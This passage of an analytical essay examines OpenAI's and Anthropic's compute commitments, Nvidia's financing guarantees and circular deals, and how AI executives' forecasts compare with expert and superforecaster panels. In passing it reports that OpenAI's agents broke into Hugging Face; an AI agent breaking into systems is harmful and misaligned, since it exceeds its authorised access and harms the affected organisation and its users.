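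The heads of two much richer companies have made a similar argument, though neither quantified the risks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought investing too little was the bigger risk.

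Both also had an answer to what happens if they are wrong. Pichai said that Google could use the infrastructure for its other products. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that, in the worst case, Meta would slow its building for a while and grow into what it had. How long that takes depends on how fast demand grows:

years to fill the excess = log(capacity ÷ demand) / log(yearly growth factor)

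A company with twice the compute it needs would be using all of it in about 17 months if demand grew by 62% a year. At 20% a year it would take almost four years, by which time many of the chips would be out of date.

Google and Meta can afford to wait for their AI spending to pay off because they have advertising income. OpenAI has to keep paying for its compute with revenue, cash reserves, and money from investors and lenders. The argument for overbuilding could therefore be sound for Pichai but reckless for Altman, even if they agree completely about the future of AI.

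### Debt and circular deals

In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Elizabeth Warren criticised its "speculative, debt-based industry partnerships and circular spending arrangements", which she feared might endanger the wider economy.

In a circular deal, a supplier gives its customer money that the customer then spends with the supplier. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion. Those sales don't prove that there is demand for AI, because Nvidia supplied the money and no one outside the two companies has yet paid for any AI.

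Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, replied that Nvidia's investment was to get the projects running, and that OpenAI would pay the operating costs once the data centres opened, according to Newsio (2025). This is a reasonable use of a supplier's money. Manufacturers of expensive equipment often help buyers finance it, and the arrangement works if the buyers' own customers eventually pay. Many of OpenAI's customers do pay, but its $50 billion of annualised revenue isn't yet enough to cover what it has ordered.

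The Ohio lease ties the companies together more closely. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW, about half of the campus by Lilly's figure. According to Deutscher, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant can be found. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia would cover any loss in value, up to $105 billion. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

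Such a guarantee makes it easier to build, but it concentrates the risk. The most likely reason for OpenAI to leave is weak demand for AI. Other tenants would then be scarce and the site would be worth less, and Nvidia would have to pay when it was selling fewer chips and could least afford to. The size of the guarantee also suggests that SB Energy or its lenders didn't want to rely on OpenAI's promise alone.

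This weakens Altman's assurance that the market would deal with a mistake. OpenAI's shareholders would lose money, but so would Nvidia's, Oracle's and SoftBank's. On the day after the *Journal*'s report about flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell by 8%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell by 12%. The report wasn't the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had just had a difficult Senate hearing.

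Critics also doubted that OpenAI would refuse public help. Ten days before Altman's post, the company had asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand American industrial capacity. Altman answered that the request was for the whole sector, not OpenAI's data centres. The Decoder argued that this distinction was real but incomplete, because taxpayers would still take on risk and OpenAI would be among the biggest beneficiaries.

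Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he had the impression some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He didn't name the companies, but they were competitors of his own. Altman's post shows that OpenAI had at least a spending total, a time period and a list of expected sources of revenue. But it didn't explain what would happen if revenue came a year late, which was the case that worried Amodei most.

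Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, more than OpenAI's reported $750 billion, but they run to 2045. Up to the end of 2030, Anthropic owes about $106 billion a year, or 1.6 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's commitments come to about $184 billion a year, or 2.6 times its revenue as calculated by Anthropic's method. By this rough measure, OpenAI's commitments are about two-thirds larger relative to its revenue.

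### Who judged better in 2026

Anthropic ran short of compute in the spring and later paid extra for capacity at short notice. Its shortage supports Altman's view that running short is a serious and likely risk, since Anthropic had tried harder than any other company to calculate how much to buy. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn supports Amodei's view that growth can stop without warning after a company has signed its contracts. So far, Anthropic's mistake has cost much less than OpenAI's. Anthropic ended the third quarter with a small loss, while OpenAI had a huge one.

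We can't conclude from OpenAI's flat revenue that it has bought too much compute. People at the company blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, and a company with an unpopular model would have weak sales however much compute it owned. Some customers probably chose Anthropic or Google instead. Altman's argument was mostly about how much AI the world would want, and he may have judged that well, but OpenAI has to pay its bills from its own share of that demand.

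This also affects how useful his fallback would be. If OpenAI loses customers to rivals while the market keeps growing, it could rent its spare computers to them, as Musk rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If demand for AI falls short everywhere, nobody will pay a good price for them.

The larger problem is that most of the capacity OpenAI announced in 2025 will open in 2027 or later, and the Ohio campus won't be finished until 2032. Revenue in November 2026 can't show whether a data centre due in 2028 was a good purchase. By 2028, the pause in growth may have ended or led to something worse. OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, and its advertising business had reached $3 billion a year, so growth could resume quickly.

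The accounts for 2028 would be a fairer test, because much of the disputed capacity should be running by then. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so both companies should be publishing audited figures. The test would be whether each company's revenue covered its compute bill for the year, how much of its contracted capacity it had cancelled or rented to others, and how often it had turned paying customers away. A company that covered its bill and cancelled or rented out little capacity, but often turned customers away, would have bought too little.

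## Executives' forecasts compared with those of outside forecasters

Amodei underestimated Anthropic's growth in 2026, and OpenAI overestimated its own. Those forecasts are hard to judge without knowing what well-informed outsiders expected. The best source on that is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting.

### Who the panel asks, and how

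*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys. The researchers recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, choosing people whom a government might consult. The panel also includes a sample of the American public and "superforecasters", most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence tournament for forecasting world events. The second survey, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

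Panellists see the resolution criteria and past data before they answer. For a quantity such as a test score, they give a median and a range that should contain the result half the time, so the institute can later check whether their ranges were too narrow. The institute also ties rewards to accuracy, using scoring rules like the Brier score. A chief executive making a forecast on a podcast chooses the wording and how much doubt to admit, and isn't paid according to the forecast's accuracy.

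People at the leading AI laboratories, whose forecasts matter most for this comparison, made up 18% of those invited to join the panel but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the laboratory staff's answers extra weight, which barely changed the results, but weighting can't show what those who declined would have said. Industry professionals as a group made much the same forecasts as economists and policy researchers. This suggests that working in AI doesn't by itself make people expect what Amodei expects, but it remains possible that working at Anthropic does.

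### Company leaders and the panel on the same subjects

Murphy and colleagues set the leaders' public statements beside the panel's answers but warn that the two aren't directly comparable. The two differ greatly on jobs. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. That August, Musk replied "Your estimates are about right" to a post on X that said AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

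The median expert expected white-collar employment to be 2% higher in 2030. Continuing the past trend would have made it 6.8% higher, so experts did expect a loss compared with the trend:

1.02 ÷ 1.068 ≈ 0.955, or about 4.5% fewer jobs

The experts and the executives therefore agree on the direction, but the executives expect a far larger effect.

Executives and outside forecasters also disagree about AI's overall importance. Hassabis said in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". When the Forecasting Research Institute first asked about AI's importance, the average expert gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", a category that includes the Industrial Revolution. The public gave 22%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the question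 was repeated in April and May 2026, experts gave 35% and superforecasters about 32%.

Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to the leaders' claims. This widely quoted comparison is weaker than it looks, because the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of them would choose it should answer 23%, but so should someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The institute later corrected the wording.

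In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050. The superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On these figures, the median expert gives a 50% chance by the late 2050s, almost thirty years after Hassabis's latest forecast window ends in October 2029. The panel's definition is strict, requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Hassabis's definition has no cost limit, but it requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, so the difference in definitions can't explain most of the gap.

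Outside forecasters' dates aren't necessarily more stable than executives'. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between two rounds a year apart, whereas the middle of Hassabis's range has never moved by as much as four years.

The panel's three groups also differ from one another. The first two rows below come from Murphy and colleagues, the third from the spring 2026 survey, and the last from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on a survey run in May and June.

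| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event | 62% | 70% | 35% |

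If the event in the last row happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031, so the overall chance by 2031 is about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could do damage on that scale within 6 to 12 months. The survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts might give a higher figure now.

### Where outsiders were too slow

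In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats such surprises as a danger in themselves, because safety measures fall behind.

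Forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. But the forecasters overestimated carbon removal, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

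Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Accuracy depended heavily on when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the model already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before seeing it.

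The expert panel again underestimated progress, this time over a longer period. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel, adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

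Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the longest task horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

The panel's clearest failure was in mathematics. In 2025, it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded. Both deadlines in the panel's question were years away, so the forecasts can already be scored:

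| Position among the experts | Chance by 2030 | Brier score | Chance by 2040 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 81% | 0.04 |

At least three-quarters of the experts did no better on the 2030 question than someone who always answers 50%. They still did far better than AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

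No head of an AI company seems to have given a probability for this question, so the executives can't be scored against the outside forecasters. Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level ability by early 2027 pointed in the right direction, at least for mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came closest. In 2025 he thought it likely that AI "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year.

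Todd's explanation for his own errors probably applies to many other forecasters. If a score rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will reach 16% two steps later, but someone who thinks in percentage points expects 8%. Todd also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might partly fade, and it didn't.

Some outsiders avoided these errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers thought extreme, forecast that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by late 2025. The actual figure was about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Todd estimates that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

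Outsiders also did better on the economy than on AI itself. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds no such effect. By contrast, Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI by extending trends were good at predicting capabilities but much worse at predicting politics and culture.

### Where executives were too fast

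Executives have mostly been wrong about what AI would do in workplaces. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. It looks less wrong a year later, at least inside AI companies such as OpenAI, whose researchers now use agents heavily.

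Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, went much further in 2025. He described AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" and said "we basically have that by the end of next year" (quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*). With less than a month left in 2026, the best public data from inside a company suggest that OpenAI's agents finish a task of about 2.2 hours unaided half the time. Suleyman's forecast will be far wrong unless he meant only that an agent can be left running.

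Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said AI would probably be able to do any job done at a screen "better, faster, and cheaper" by 2026. Even at Anthropic, people still led most of the AI research in August.

Amodei's unemployment forecast can't be judged yet, because its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. May 2026 passed without a large effect on employment. He also said "could", so even 5% unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly refute him.

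People sometimes treat executives' hopes for economic growth as forecasts. Murphy and colleagues write that AI leaders forecast systems that will "supercharge GDP growth by the 2030s", and support this by quoting Amodei on growth of 20% a year in the developing world. But Amodei called this "a dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for", so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast if growth there stays at 5%.

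Executives can also be too slow, as Amodei was about Anthropic's revenue in 2026.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic overall, and suggests reading a forecast of six months as six to eighteen. This correction works for Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, if the forecast is limited to Anthropic's merged code, where AI's share passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after he spoke. It fails for Musk's self-driving cars, which took at least four times as long as he expected in 2015. The correction fits the last 18 months of AI, when progress was unusually fast, and may not work in a slower period.

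### Attempts to score executives in bulk

Executives have scored poorly on several websites that grade forecasts. By mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five of its 12 forecasts and found only one correct. The five included one each from Altman, Amodei and Musk, all of which were wrong.

The site says it picks "the loudest public predictions", which presumably favours bold ones. Even its one hit is questionable. It credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with forecasting that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the exchange behind that entry, Yudkowsky committed only to a probability above 16%, which does not amount to predicting a gold medal. His estimate was still better than that of his opponent, Paul Christiano, who gave less than 8%.

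Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is a larger collection, with 44 statements made by 30 people since 1950. Musk has the most, with six, while Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg have two each. The list contains only misses, so it can't show how often anyone is right. Someone who made 100 forecasts and got 90 right would have ten entries, twice as many as someone who made five and got them all wrong.

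Only two of the 44 misses were too pessimistic. Keenable takes this as a sign that forecasters err towards optimism, but its rules make that result likely. They count a forecast only after its deadline has passed, which leaves out pessimistic forecasts that have already proved wrong but whose deadlines are still ahead. For example, the researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054 were too pessimistic by 28 years, but their forecast won't qualify until the 2050s.

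The sites also differ in how they handle vague statements. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) notes them without scoring them, which rewards executives for being vague. Keenable includes some hedged statements and marks them as low-confidence. It also counts a corporate goal of a billion AI agents, set by Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Shane Legg gave a probability distribution in which AGI might come early, and Keenable grades the early part of his range as if it were his forecast.

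Taylor judges forecasts by what seems to matter. She marked Amodei's 90% forecast "false in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines of code is a relevant measure. This replaces the quantity Amodei named with another one, though it may be good judgement about AI. She finds that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term forecasts tend to expect impressive things.

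The State of AI Report, written by investors, keeps a fuller record. It publishes about ten forecasts each year and grades all of them the next. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half. Little can be concluded about skill from these rates without knowing how hard the questions were, but they aren't inflated by leaving out failed forecasts.

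### Finance chiefs and ranges that are too narrow

There is a much larger record of forecasts by executives in other industries. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns collected from finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time.

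If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred in the right place, this shows how much wider the ranges should have been. An 80% range has to extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side, while one that succeeds 36% of the time extends only 0.47:

1.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.7 times as wide

In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years. If he meant that as an 80% range, widening it by the same factor would give about 1.1 to 3.9 years, or roughly the end of 2027 to the late summer of 2030. This is only an illustration, because he gave no probability and the stock market may be harder to predict than one's own technology. But the study also found that executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and that their companies invested and borrowed more.

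Overly narrow ranges are a different fault from optimism. A finance chief can guess too high as often as too low and still be far too sure of each guess. Musk's self-driving dates were all too early, so wider ranges around them would have corrected only part of the error.

### Whether the record can rank individuals

No available dataset supports a ranking of AI executives by forecasting skill. AI Forecast Ledger has one settled forecast for each of three chief executives, and Keenable lists no successful forecasts. If one executive were right 70% of the time and another 50%, a checker would need about 90 independent forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

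Comparing forecasters fairly also requires forecasts that are about equally difficult. Musk has mostly made forecasts about cars and rockets, and Amodei about code and revenue, so their success rates would differ even if they were equally skilled. Probabilities would make the forecasts easier to score, but executives seldom give them. Musk did in December 2024, when he put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". If it doesn't, his Brier score for that forecast will be about 1, the worst possible.

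Even a reliable ranking of forecasters by short-term accuracy might not show whose forecasts about AGI to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks to humanity. Accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as inaccurate ones did.

Executives could provide the missing data by answering the expert panel's questions under the same rules and on the same dates as everyone else. As they are reluctant to do so, AI forecasts may offer another basis for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several AI systems probably forecast about as well as superforecasters on its benchmark. Whenever an executive predicted that something would happen by a certain date, a checker could ask such a system the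 same day for the probability that it would, so that neither forecast had the benefit of hindsight.
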